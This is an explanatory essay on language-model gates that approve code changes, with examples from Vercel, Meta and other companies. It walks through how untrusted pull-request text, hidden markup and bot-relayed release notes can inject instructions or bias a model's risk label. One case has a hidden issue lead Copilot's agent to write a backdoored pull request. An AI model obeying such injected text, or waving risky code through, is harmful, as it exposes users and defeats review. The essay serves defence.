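# Untrusted repository text as an input to deployment decisions made by language models

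## How a code change reaches production, and where a language model decides

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every version of every file. To change a running product, a developer proposes an edit to the repository. The edit goes through tests, approvals and usually a review by another engineer before it reaches production, the live system that serves users. Some teams now use a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text, to do part of that review and to decide whether a human must review the edit at all. The model often receives the author's explanation of the edit along with the code. The author therefore supplies part of the evidence for approval, and a careless or dishonest explanation may get code approved that would have been rejected if judged by itself.

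### From commit to merge

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop wants customers to stay logged in for thirty days instead of one. She changes one number in a settings file and saves the edit as a *commit*, a recorded set of edits with her name, the time and a short message describing the change. The *diff* is the set of lines that the change adds and removes, here one of each. She opens a *pull request*, a request to merge the change into the main branch, which is the version of the code that the team builds its product from. The pull request has a title, a description and room for comments. *Change metadata* is the text and records attached to the diff, such as the commit message, the pull request's title and description, the branch name, the author field and labels.

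Companies use different terms for a proposed code change. GitLab users open "merge requests". At Meta, "diff" means the whole proposal, which developers submit with a description and a test plan (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*).

The pull request starts the *CI/CD pipeline* (continuous integration and continuous delivery), the automated steps that build, test, merge and deploy a change. On GitHub, a widely used host for repositories, a team lists these steps in a workflow file, and they run on a machine called a runner. According to Microsoft, whose security researchers examined such workflows in 2026, a runner may hold the repository's contents, the text of the pull request, and keys to cloud services and package registries. For the log-in change, the pipeline would build the shop's software and run its tests. One test probably checks that customers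 can log in, but the team is less likely to have written one that fails when a log-in lasts too long.

Passing the tests does not by itself let the change in. *Branch protection* is the set of rules that a change must satisfy before it can enter a branch. As GitHub's *About protected branches* explains, an administrator can require a number of approving reviews, and can also require particular status checks, which are results that tests or outside services attach to a commit. Some of the fine print matters once software starts to hand out approvals:

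- By default the rules do not bind administrators.
- A required check that the pipeline skipped counts as satisfied.
- Any person or integration with write permission can set the result of a check, unless the administrator names the one app whose results count.
- A team can set a pull request to merge automatically as soon as it meets every requirement, so the last approval may also be the merge.

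A repository may contain a CODEOWNERS file, in which each line pairs a pattern of file paths with the people or teams responsible for them. GitHub asks these owners for a review whenever a pull request changes their files, but according to GitHub's *About code owners*, their approval is required only if an administrator turns that requirement on, in which case one owner's approval is enough. Suppose the shop's security team owns the session settings and the requirement is on. The developer's one-line edit then needs approval from a member of that team, however she describes it. She can't avoid this by removing the team from CODEOWNERS in the same pull request, because GitHub reads the file from the base branch, the one the change would enter. Once merged, the removal would affect later pull requests, so GitHub advises teams to give the CODEOWNERS file an owner too.

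These rules use file paths, test results and permissions to determine what a change needs, and none of them depends on the description's content. The optional rule that cancels an old approval when new code arrives compares the current diff with the one the reviewer approved. The description mainly affects the human reviewer, who reads it to learn what the change is for.

### Rollout and rollback

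Once a change is merged, it can be deployed. In Google's experience, new software and new configuration trigger most incidents, and *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on reliability, recommends that teams expose a change gradually. A *canary* is a partial, time-limited deployment whose behaviour the team compares with that of the unchanged remainder. If a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, instead of the 20% it would be if the version were deployed everywhere at once. When the canary does visibly worse than the rest, the team stops and performs a *rollback*, which *Canary Release* describes as routing users back to the old version. Software can make this comparison without a language model. For example, the deployment tool Argo Rollouts promotes or rolls back a version according to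 measured indicators.

A canary catches faults that change the metrics a team monitors, typically error codes and response times. The thirty-day log-in affects neither, even though a thief with a stolen laptop would stay logged in for a month. When a change weakens security without breaking anything, gradual rollout limits how many customers are exposed at first but gives the team little reason to stop, so catching the problem depends mostly on review.

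### Where the model's answer counts

An *LLM gate* is a language model whose classification of a change determines which checks the change must pass. The model labels the change, and a *decision policy*, the fixed rules around the model, turns that label and other facts into an action such as approve, hold or deploy. A label that is harmless in one pipeline can therefore decide the outcome in another.

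In its weakest form, the label is advice that a reviewer can ignore. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review*, a design proposal, would show users a risk level from Low to Critical and leave the routing of reviews for later. The label has more force when the policy turns it into an approval. Unblocked's *Risk assessment* describes an optional setting that approves a pull request if its risk is low and an automated review finds no issues. Such an approval can satisfy branch protection without a human reviewer. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a classifier that works this way at the software company Vercel. If the repository also merges automatically, the label in effect decides the merge.

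A model can also decide how fast a change spreads. The 2026 FOSDEM talk *Self healing rollouts automating production fixes with agentic AI* demonstrated a pipeline in which an LLM evaluates the canary and the tool promotes the new version or rolls it back based on that evaluation. A policy could also use a risk label assigned before the merge to choose between a short and a long canary.

The dangerous mistake in all of these arrangements is a *false LOW*, where the gate labels a risky change low risk. If the change is labelled LOW, then approved and merged automatically, the thirty-day log-in could reach customers without anyone reading the line. A compulsory CODEOWNERS review would still catch it, unless the policy lets the model's approval count as the owner's.

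If a gate only returns a label, an attacker who controls its output can only choose among the available labels. Control of an *agent*, a model that can use tools to run commands, read files, push commits and post comments, may give the attacker access to everything the agent's tools and keys can reach. Microsoft's researchers showed that repository text could lead one coding agent to expose a key from its runner. They recommend a "Rule of Two", under which an AI workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate outside through tools.

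That advice is sensible for agents, but a label-only gate passes the test too easily. The gate has no tools and needs no secrets, yet its label can still put code into production because the decision policy acts on it. Removing a model's tools limits the kinds of harm an attacker can do, but it doesn't prevent a false LOW label.

### Why data can act as an instruction

*Prompt injection* is text in the data given to a model that the model follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that it happens because of how these models work. A model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The program around a gate joins the team's instructions, the pull request's title and description, and the diff into one such sequence. The model predicts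 the most likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until it has produced a label. Nothing in this procedure enforces a boundary between the team's instructions and the material the model was given to examine.

In his title, David C draws a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can mark which part of the prompt is data, or train a model to give priority to their own instructions, and David C expects such measures to make attacks harder. He doubts that they can rule attacks out, but says only that it is "very possible" that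 there will never be a complete fix. His argument rests on the design of present models rather than on any measurement, so a different design could invalidate it.

One of his examples is close to an LLM gate. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview. The system has no tools to hijack. It only produces verdicts, and the candidate only wants a favourable one.

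Untrusted text can also win a favourable verdict without hidden commands. For example, a developer can describe a change to log-in security as a tidy-up of the settings. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, which it calls "judgment manipulation". The model has to read untrusted data to reach a decision, and that data can sway the decision even when the model never mistakes it for a command. A filter that found every hidden instruction would therefore not solve this problem. A rule that covers both problems has to address any influence that untrusted text has on the decision.

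### Biba's integrity rule

Security engineers have had such a rule since the 1970s. In security, *integrity* concerns whether information is fit to be relied on. Kenneth Biba developed this idea for military computers in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He gave each piece of data a level based on the damage its sabotage could do, and each running program a level that depended on how far its user could be trusted. Besides direct tampering, he worried about programs that read poor-quality data and then write to something important. An LLM gate fits that description because it reads what a change's author has written, and its label leads to an approval that guards the main branch.

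Biba's strict policy gives each program and object x an integrity level il(x). A program s may read an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), and may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s). If information passes from an object o₁ through s into another object o₂, the reading condition gives il(s) ≤ il(o₁) and the writing condition gives il(o₂) ≤ il(s), so il(o₂) ≤ il(o₁). The same argument holds for a chain of any length, so low-integrity data can never reach anything of a higher level. *SPA* (2026), a design for securing LLM agents, applies the same principle, that low-integrity data should not influence actions that need higher-integrity inputs.

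Biba also described two looser policies, and the differences among his policies correspond well to the choices a gate's builder has.

| Policy | What the program may do | What it would mean for an LLM gate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Read only data at or above its own level | A gate with power to approve never receives the description |
| Low-water mark | Read anything, but drop to the level of the lowest data read: il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)) | The gate may read the description, and then can no longer approve |
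| Ring | Read anything and keep its level; only writing has limits | The gate reads the description and keeps its power to approve |

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the low-water mark to agents, so a model that has read untrusted data may not authorise a high-integrity action. David C reaches much the same conclusion from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, who proposed that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it processes.

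A gate that reads a change's title and description and can still approve the change follows Biba's ring policy, even if its builders don't think of it that way. Biba acknowledged that under this policy the program itself must keep bad data from corrupting what it writes, and someone must verify that it does. It is hard to see how anyone would verify this for a language model that has no internal boundary between instructions and data.

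The author of a change writes both the diff and the description, so Biba's rule applies to the code too. A gate that followed the strict policy could not read the diff, and under the low-water mark it would lose its power to approve as soon as it read the first line. Every working LLM gate therefore breaks the rule for the diff, because the diff is what it has to judge. The description, which the pipeline will never run, is *low-trust text*, meaning text in the model's input that someone without authority over the decision could have written. A team can choose whether to let it count. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* offers a softer standard than Biba's, on which a decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data, but this leaves open whether the author's account of a change is relevant to its risk.

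This raises the question of what a developer should be able to influence merely by describing a change. One can test a description's influence by keeping the diff fixed, swapping the description for another, and checking whether the decision changes and in which direction. Some influence may be welcome. If the developer at the shop writes that her one-line edit weakens log-in security and that she is unsure about it, the gate can make good use of her description by sending the change to a human. But if she writes that the edit is a routine tidy-up, and the gate waives review because she said so, she has in effect approved her own change.

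## Who can write each piece of text the model reads

Several people and programs may have written parts of a pull request, even though it looks like one person's account of one change. At the online shop, the developer wrote the title and the commit message. A customer may have written the bug report she links to, a colleague may have added a label, and a bot may have pasted in a comment. An LLM gate can receive all of this as one run of text. The weight each piece deserves depends on who could have written it, whether the platform checked that person's identity, and whether the text could have changed since a reviewer approved the code.

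### The fields one by one

The table below assumes a public project on GitHub. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five levels of access: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. Someone with no role in a public project can do roughly what the read role allows. Outsiders normally work in a *fork*, a personal copy of the repository, and send pull requests from there.

| Text | Who can write it | What the platform authenticates | Can it change after approval? |
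|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message | Whoever makes the commit, including an outsider with a fork | Nothing, unless the commit carries a signature | Only in a replacement commit, though the diff may stay the same |
| Author name and email | Whoever makes the commit, who can enter any name | Nothing, unless the commit carries a signature | As for the commit message |
| Branch name | Whoever creates the branch | Nothing about the wording | People with the write role can rename branches in the main repository |
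| Pull request title and description | Whoever opens the pull request | The account that opened it | Yes, and the diff stays the same |
| Comments | Anyone who can read the project; people with the write role can also edit other people's | The account that posted the comment | Yes |
| Labels | People with the triage role or higher | The account and its role | Yes |
| Linked issues | Anyone who can read the project | The account that opened the issue | Yes |
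| File names | Whoever wrote the change | Nothing about the wording | Only with a new commit, which alters the diff |
| Code comments | Whoever wrote the change | Nothing about the wording | Only with a new commit, which alters the diff |
| Release notes copied by a bot | The maintainers of the outside package | The bot's account, but not the notes' authors | Yes, as part of the description |

Anyone with the write role can edit other people's comments, so a comment under the security lead's name may contain another engineer's words. A gate that receives only the current text can't detect the edit. Anyone with read access can submit a review, but only reviews from people with the write role count as approvals. Branch protection enforces this rule, but a model may treat "looks safe to me" in the discussion as an approval even if the person who wrote it lacks the write role.

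Fewer people can apply labels, but some of them cannot push or approve code. If the shop's decision policy sends anything labelled "hotfix" down a faster route, anyone with the triage role can send a change that way.

Timing matters most for the title and description. GitHub's optional rule for cancelling old approvals compares diffs, so by its terms an approval remains valid after someone rewrites the description. A developer could therefore change the description after the gate has read it and before a later reader sees it. Checks run again after each edit only if the team sets them up to do so.

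File names and code comments are part of the diff, so a gate that ignores the description still reads prose written by the change's author. A pull request can also change the files that configure an AI agent, which is one of the attack routes in *GitInject* (2026).

### Facts the platform sets itself

An attacker can write almost nothing into some inputs. *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2* (Lobacevski, 2021) contrasts titles, comments and branch names with facts such as the base repository's name, the pull request's number and the commit hash. A *commit hash* is a fingerprint that Git, the version-control program, computes from a commit's contents. The commit's author chooses those contents but cannot put a sentence into the hash, and any edit to the commit, even to its message, changes the hash.

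sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule*, an automated check for workflows that call AI agents, applies much the same division to prompts. It accepts issue numbers, repository names, commit hashes and run numbers, and raises a warning for titles, descriptions, comments, branch names and commit messages. Its list of suspect fields omits the author's name and email address, both of which fall under the patterns in GitHub's *Script injections*.

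The platform also identifies the account that opened a pull request, because someone had to log in to it. A policy can therefore hold every change from an account outside the company without relying on any text that account wrote. These facts identify the change and the account, but they don't show whether the change is safe or its description is accurate.

### When a title ran as a command

*Script injection* led engineers to list untrusted fields before LLM gates existed. Workflows often pass text to a shell, a program that runs written commands, for example to check that a pull request's title follows the team's format. If the workflow pastes the title into the script, the shell runs any command the title contains. File names can carry the same attack, and according to sysdesign-wiki an attacker used them against a scanner belonging to the software company Datadog.

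Nx, a build tool whose packages had about six million installs a week, suffered an attack through a title in August 2025. The team's security advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* reproduces, gives the dates:

- On 21 August the team merged a workflow that printed each pull request's title while checking its format. About six hours later, someone pointed out on X that a title could run commands.
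- On 22 August the team removed the workflow from its main branch.
- On 24 August an attacker opened a pull request with commands in the title. The team believes that it targeted an outdated branch where the workflow survived, since GitHub at that time ran this type of workflow from the branch that the pull request would enter. The commands started the team's publishing workflow with altered code, which sent the attacker a key for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages.
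- On 26 August the attacker used the key to publish malicious versions of Nx. They searched users' machines for credentials, and npm removed the infected versions of the main package about four hours after the first appeared.

In *S1ngularity*, the company's post-mortem, Strumpflohner names three conditions that made this possible. The title check ran with the main repository's permissions instead of an outsider's. An old default setting gave its token, a temporary credential, read and write access. Another program could also start the publishing workflow.

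The team had known about the flaw for two days and thought it mild because the title check had no secrets. Branch protection kept the token from writing to the main branch, but the token could still start another workflow that had a secret. Someone could similarly underestimate the risk of an LLM gate that has no secrets.

The usual fix for script injection works less well for models. Lobacevski recommended storing the title in an environment variable, a named value that the script looks up while running, so that the shell handles the title as plain text. A properly written script never parses the variable's contents as commands, but a model that opens the variable reads the title as tokens alongside everything else. For this reason, sisaku-security is too optimistic when it recommends the same step for prompts and claims that the model then receives the title as data, not as an instruction.

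### What a signed commit proves

Git lets people enter any name and email address as a commit's author. By default, GitHub shows no verification status on an unsigned commit, according to its *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*, so a false name comes with no warning. An outsider could name the shop's head of security as the author, and a gate that reads the author field would receive that name. The pull request would still come from the outsider's account, so the account is a better basis for a policy than the author field.

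A *signed commit* carries a cryptographic signature made with a private key. GitHub marks the commit "Verified" if it can verify the signature, and an administrator can require signatures on a branch. The signature covers the commit message, so rewording the message invalidates the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the commit, but not that the message is true. The developer at the shop can sign the commit containing her thirty-day log-in change with the message "routine tidy-up of settings", and GitHub will still mark it "Verified". The signature doesn't cover the pull request's title, description or comments, which GitHub stores outside the commit.

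Even as proof of identity the mark needs care. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* gives several details that matter to anyone who wants a policy to rely on it:

- The person who signs a commit may name somebody else as its author. GitHub downgrades the mark to "Partially verified" only if that author has turned on an optional setting called vigilant mode.
- A verified commit stays verified after its owner revokes the key or leaves the project.
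- GitHub itself signs edits that people make through its website. A thief who takes over a logged-in browser could therefore produce verified commits without stealing a signing key.
- One of GitHub's merge methods, "Rebase and Merge", creates new versions of the commits without verified signatures.

### Text relayed by a trusted bot

Dependabot is GitHub's bot for updating *dependencies*, the outside packages that a project uses. It opens a pull request when a newer version appears. *Dependabot now supports fetching release notes and changelogs for Docker images* (GitHub, 2023) explains that these pull requests can include release notes, changelogs and commit history from the dependency's own repository, to help people "quickly evaluate the stability risk" of the upgrade. An LLM gate would probably use this text for the same purpose. Although the pull request comes from Dependabot's real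 account, people outside the project wrote the text, and a dishonest maintainer of the dependency can describe a harmful release as a minor fix.

Snyk's security audit *dependabot-review* (2026) gives a medium-risk warning to an add-on that tells an agent to fetch and interpret upstream release notes when deciding whether to merge. The audit identifies an exposure but does not report an attack.

Outsiders can also get past checks that rely on a bot's name. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* examined two widely used AI tools for workflows, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. By default, only users and bots with write access could start them. If a team allowed all bots, the tools checked only that the account's name had the ending GitHub gives to bots, so an outsider could register a bot and pass the check. If a team allowed one bot by name and that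 name was free, an attacker could register it.

Wiz also confirmed that an outsider could make Dependabot appear as the account behind the outsider's own pull request. BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* treats this as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. After Wiz reported its findings, OpenAI stopped its tool from trusting Dependabot automatically, and Anthropic clarified its documentation. These changes address who may start the tool, but a genuine Dependabot pull request can still contain a stranger's release notes.

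### Text that only the model sees

GitHub displays descriptions and comments as formatted pages, but a model may receive the source text, which can contain text that people don't see on the page. The source can include HTML comments, which browsers don't display, and characters that take up no visible space. Images can have alternative text that sighted readers don't see, and links can have titles that appear only when the mouse pointer is over them. According to Wiz, Anthropic's tool tries to remove all of these before its model reads the text, so the tool's developers evidently regard them as routes for an attack.

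So the reviewer and the model may base their decisions on different text. A reviewer who reads the description on the page and finds it harmless has not checked the hidden part. If a team expects people to catch misleading text, it has to show them exactly what the model received.

### Four authors behind the same fields

Outsiders are the easiest authors for a policy to handle. They can write nearly everything in the table except labels, but GitHub records their accounts as external, so a fixed rule can send their changes to a human. Outsiders cannot open pull requests in a company's private repository, but text they wrote still gets in through bug reports that employees link and release notes that bots copy.

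An employee with the write role can also apply labels, edit other people's comments and set the results of checks. Authenticating employees does little to show that their descriptions are accurate, because they may describe a change carelessly or play down its risk to get a fix out before the weekend. Misleading descriptions written without malice probably come mostly from employees.

A thief with an employee's account looks the same as the employee in every field, and may have the "Verified" mark. A rule requiring approval from a second person still helps, because the thief would have to steal another account. If a gate's approval can replace the second person's, the thief no longer needs that other account.

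A coding agent poses a harder problem. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) describes an attack in which text hidden in an issue leads GitHub's Copilot agent to write a pull request containing a backdoor. The pull request then comes from an agent the project trusts, which also wrote the description. Under Biba's low-water mark, both the code and the description should drop to the integrity level of the issue the agent read. No field in the table records what the agent read, so a gate cannot apply that rule unless the team keeps its own record.

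### Messages that do not match the code

A gate could hold any change whose description does not match the diff. In 2018, for example, a change to the JavaScript library event-stream was described as a routine update but added a dependency that stole Bitcoin keys. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that case and measures how well six open models detect mismatches.

Researchers took 50,000 commits from Apache projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 falsify the messages by naming the wrong function, file, component or operation, giving a false purpose, leaving out a significant change, or adding an imaginary one. To check the results, they had the same model write its own message for each diff. They kept an original message only if it agreed with the model's new message, and a falsified one only if it disagreed with the new message and the original agreed. This left 32,160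 true messages and 19,967 false ones. They then examined 700 of the false messages by hand and confirmed 694.

The paper reports as its main result that the models caught 85.95% of the false messages on average but recognised only 63.8% of the true ones. These figures appear to be swapped. The paper also gives each model's detection rate for each of the seven kinds of falsehood. Weighting these rates by the number of messages of each kind gives 73.05% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 22.08% for Llama-3.1-8B, exactly the figures the paper reports for *true* messages. The same is true of the other four models to within rounding, and the reported accuracies are consistent with the two figures only if they are swapped.

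With that correction, the models caught about 64% of false messages and accepted about 86% of true ones. The corrected order also fits the 1,507 commits that all six models misjudged, since 1,272 of them had false messages. The models were more likely to accept a false message than to doubt a true one, which is worse for a gate than the reverse.

False purposes were the hardest to detect. With a plain prompt, the models caught between 16% and 67% of them. In one case, the message claimed that removing a debugging line would improve monitoring, when the real purpose was to fix a bug. The diff showed the line being removed but gave no evidence about whether this would improve monitoring, and none of the prompting methods led to the right answer. The models did better on messages that omitted a significant change, which is what someone hiding a risky line might write. They caught 26% to 85%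 of these, but that range comes from only 176 examples.

The test probably overstates the models' ability. Its filter discarded more than a third of the original messages because Claude's version conflicted with the human's, and this probably removed the ambiguous cases. But all six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The experiment also included no attempts to deceive a gate.

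False alarms would limit the method even with a good model. On the corrected figures, Kimi-K2-Instruct, the best of the six models at catching false messages, flagged 85% of them and 17% of the true ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 pull requests have a false message. The model would flag about 43 of these and about 165 of the 950 with true messages, so four in five alarms would be mistaken. That may be tolerable if an alarm only sends the change to a reviewer.

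A mismatch between a commit message and its edit is weak evidence about intent, because ordinary messages are often poor. Zhang and colleagues cite one study of five open-source projects in which about 44% of commit messages lacked sufficient detail, and another of more than 23,000 projects in which 14% were blank. An accurate message is even weaker evidence that the edit is safe. For example, "Keep customers logged in for thirty days instead of one" accurately describes the developer's edit, which still weakens the shop's security.

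## How deployed classifiers turn a change into a decision

Every LLM gate has the same basic form. The model M produces a label ℓ = M(p, d, t) from the team's prompt p, the diff d and the low-trust text t. The decision policy π then selects an action a = π(ℓ, f), where f stands for facts the platform supplies, such as the number of changed files or the account that opened the pull request. As long as f contains no prose, the author's description can affect the action only by changing ℓ. Companies that have published accounts of their gates tend to describe π in detail and say much less about t.

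### Vercel's two labels

Vercel built its gate for a monorepo, a single repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Phamous and colleagues report that before the experiment, a pull request took an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged. Reviewers approved more than half without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. The company concluded that most reviews caught nothing, and used Google's Gemini model to identify pull requests that could be merged without review.

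The classifier reads the diff, title and description and chooses between two labels, HIGH and LOW. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers styling, tests, documentation, features that users can't yet see, and refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The classifier returns JSON, a text format with named fields, in a fixed order: quotations from the diff, a rationale, a list of changes, and the label. If it finds no evidence of risk in the code, it defaults to LOW.

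Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always labeled HIGH, and one that touches a path protected by CODEOWNERS always needs human review. Otherwise, a LOW label leads to automatic approval, while a HIGH label triggers a warning comment and a human review. Unless CODEOWNERS covered the shop's settings file, the label alone would determine whether anyone had to review the thirty-day log-in.

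Vercel introduced the gate in stages. At first the gate only recorded labels, and engineers spent about three weeks revising the prompt. Next it showed each label and rationale on the pull request, with a link for disputing them. It began approving changes labeled LOW only in the last stage.

Phamous and colleagues say that they tuned the classifier to prefer false HIGHs to false LOWs, but judging by their figures, it errs towards LOW. It labels 8% of security pull requests and 7% of data-integrity ones LOW, while it labels only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes HIGH. Some of the security changes labelled LOW may have been harmless, and the CODEOWNERS rule may have caught others.

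The post's headline figure, that 58% of pull requests merge without human review, is hard to reconcile with its statement that 43% of low-risk pull requests still received voluntary reviews. That leaves 57% of low-risk pull requests without review, so even if every pull request over the same period were low-risk, only 57% would merge without review. The 58% may come from a later period, or it may be a share of the low-risk pull requests only.

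### Does the decision rest on the diff?

Phamous and colleagues argue that putting the quotations first forces the model to reason about the code before it classifies, so that the decision is "grounded in the diff, not the PR title". The order does matter. Because the model writes its answer token by token, a label at the end can depend on the quotations. But it can also depend on the title and description, which are still in the input. If e is the set of quotations and r the rest of the reasoning, the model draws

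- e from P(e | p, d, t),
- r from P(r | p, d, t, e),
- ℓ from P(ℓ | p, d, t, e, r).

The low-trust text t appears in all three, and the field order doesn't remove it. A model could not depend on the title and description if it never received them.

In a long diff, a description could lead the model to quote the harmless lines. The shop's edit adds only one line, so the model will probably quote it accurately, but it still has to explain what the line means. A description that calls the edit a tidy-up of session settings gives the model an explanation to use. An engineer who later audits the JSON would find an accurate quotation and a plausible reason.

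The default to LOW makes it easier for a misleading description to succeed. The description only has to keep the model from noticing evidence that a change is unsafe, and doesn't have to provide evidence that it is safe.

Phamous and colleagues report no test that swaps the description while keeping the diff fixed. They filter some invisible characters and test three kinds of injection, but neither step measures how much an ordinary title influences the decision. The field order may well reduce that influence, and the quotations make mistakes easier to investigate, but this doesn't establish that the decision is based on the diff.

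A classifier can work without the description. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) presents a model for Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, that uses only features of the diff. On data from 2024, about 93% of the commits it flagged were risky, and it flagged about 79% of all risky commits. The team had not yet tried it on live deployments. They chose diff features because historical records go out of date as services change, new services have no history, and diff features preserve privacy. These reasons had little to do with attackers.

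### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta's use of language models in release decisions grew out of the *code freeze*, a period such as the Black Friday weekend when engineers may not put new code into production. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company gradually loosened this rule. At first, release engineers decided which changes could go in. Later, experts listed file paths that nobody could touch during a freeze. Meta then replaced the lists with a logistic regression, which estimates the chance of an incident from a weighted sum of facts about a change. These included how many files the change touched, whether those files had been involved in earlier incidents, and how many changes its author had merged. None of the facts was prose, so an author could not lower the score by rewording the change's title.

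*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that Meta's risk model held back only 16% of changes during the winter 2023 freeze. Engineers landed 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze, with 52% fewer outages. These results are encouraging, though other things may have changed between the two winters.

The regression could not read code, so it might flag a diff that only added comments because an earlier change to the same file had caused an incident. Abreu and colleagues therefore trained language models on past diffs, each labeled 1 if it had caused a severe incident and 0 if not. They scored each new diff by the probability the model assigned to the token "1". The team could then block whatever share of diffs it chose, starting with the highest scores.

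These models received the diff's title, the code changes with their file names, and the *test plan*, which lists the commands the author ran to check the change. The title and test plan are low-trust text. On 181,052 later diffs and 305 incidents, blocking the riskiest 10% of diffs would have caught 42.3% of the incidents with the best language model and 27.9% with the regression. Blocking the riskiest half would have caught 88.5% and 84.6%, respectively. The experiments did not test the best model without the title and test plan, so its gain over the regression could come from the code, the author's words or both.

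The score is now a general tool at the company. Meta (2025) counts 19 uses for it and related risk tools, and says the score comes from a fine-tuned version of Llama, the company's own language model, that evaluates "code changes and metadata". During one partner event in 2024, engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked.

Authors can also see the score and respond to it. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, July 2026) reports a randomised trial on 15,794 diffs in the riskiest 5%. Half went through the usual process. The other half got an extra reviewer and a warning if the author tried to land the diff without dealing with the risk. In the second group, 9.56% more diffs ended up below the high-risk threshold. The researchers take the lower scores as confirmation that authors and reviewers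 had reduced the risk. They probably often had, since reviewers also commented more. But if a diff's title and test plan still feed into the score, an author might lower it by rewording them, and the trial did not separate edits to the text from edits to the code.

### RADAR's sequence of checks

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), the system that Adams and colleagues describe, uses the Diff Risk Score as one check among several. A diff written by a person goes through these steps:

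1. Fixed rules check the author and the scope. The author needs an eligible role, or more than ten diffs in the past year, and must belong to an on-call rotation. The rules exclude open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law, and anything that requires additional reviews.
2. Further rules reject diffs that contain certain phrases or touch certain files.
3. The diff's risk score must fall within the safest 5% by default. An LLM reviewer must also place every change in a safe category, detect no sign of risk, and report confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
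4. A diff that passes may land at once, with a human review afterwards. Stricter criteria then decide whether to waive that later review too.

Changes written by software follow other routes. A *codemod* is a program that rewrites code in bulk. If it follows fixed rules, engineers approve it once and its diffs skip the LLM reviewer. An AI agent that works from a *runbook*, a standing prompt for one type of edit, must have landed enough diffs in the past 60 days with no incidents and few reverts. Runbooks on an approved list can land diffs in the safest 50%, and other automated sources can land only those in the safest 20%. Each organisation within Meta can change these limits, and one effectively turned off the risk score for diffs written by software and relied on the LLM reviewer.

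A diff advances only if it passes both learned checks, meaning that its risk score's percentile is at or below the limit and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8. Misleading text would have to get past both checks as well as the fixed rules, which is harder than changing Vercel's single label. The advantage shrinks if both models read the same misleading title, because they may then make the same mistake.

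It is only partly clear whether the two models read the author's text, because Adams and colleagues never list what either model receives. The 2024 version of the risk score read the title and test plan, and Paraspatki and colleagues still describe its input as code changes "along with associated metadata", so RADAR's risk score probably reads some of the author's words. It is more doubtful that the score uses the longer summary. Meta used summaries when it first trained the underlying model on past diffs, but the 2024 list of inputs for scoring omits them. Adams and colleagues say that the LLM reviewer reads "the actual code changes", which leaves open whether it also reads the summary.

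The threshold of 8 is also hard to interpret. Abreu and colleagues chose not to ask a model to write out a risk score because the same score might mean different things for different diffs. Adams and colleagues don't explain how the reviewer arrives at its confidence, or how often it is right when it reports an 8.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720, or 62%. The paper also claims a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a diff. A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure may be a comparison of speeds.

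### Smaller systems and a proposal

Other companies have described their own gates. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, describes its gate in *AI is approving our pull requests*. Stark (2026) writes about Ona, which sells coding agents, in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*. Bates writes about the messaging company Customer.io in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* documents a commercial product. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment* describes the first stage of the company's proposal, which was unfinished and did not yet show a risk level on any merge request.

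| System | What the model reads, as far as its makers say | What a favourable result permits | Which changes qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | The diff, the problem description and related code | Approval without a human reviewer | Those that are not too large, complex or broad |
| Ona | The diff, linked tickets and the results of running the code | Approval, after which a person merges | Under 1,000 changed lines, with no changes to log-in and permission logic, database migrations, infrastructure, audit logs or certain data formats |
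| Customer.io | The diff and the code it interacts with | Approval for merging | Those within set limits on complexity and risk |
| Cursor | The change, policy files and other agents' findings | Approval, if the team turns it on | Those at or below the team's maximum risk level |
| GitLab | The diff at first; the full proposal adds incident history, security scans and author history | Nothing yet | Every eligible merge request |

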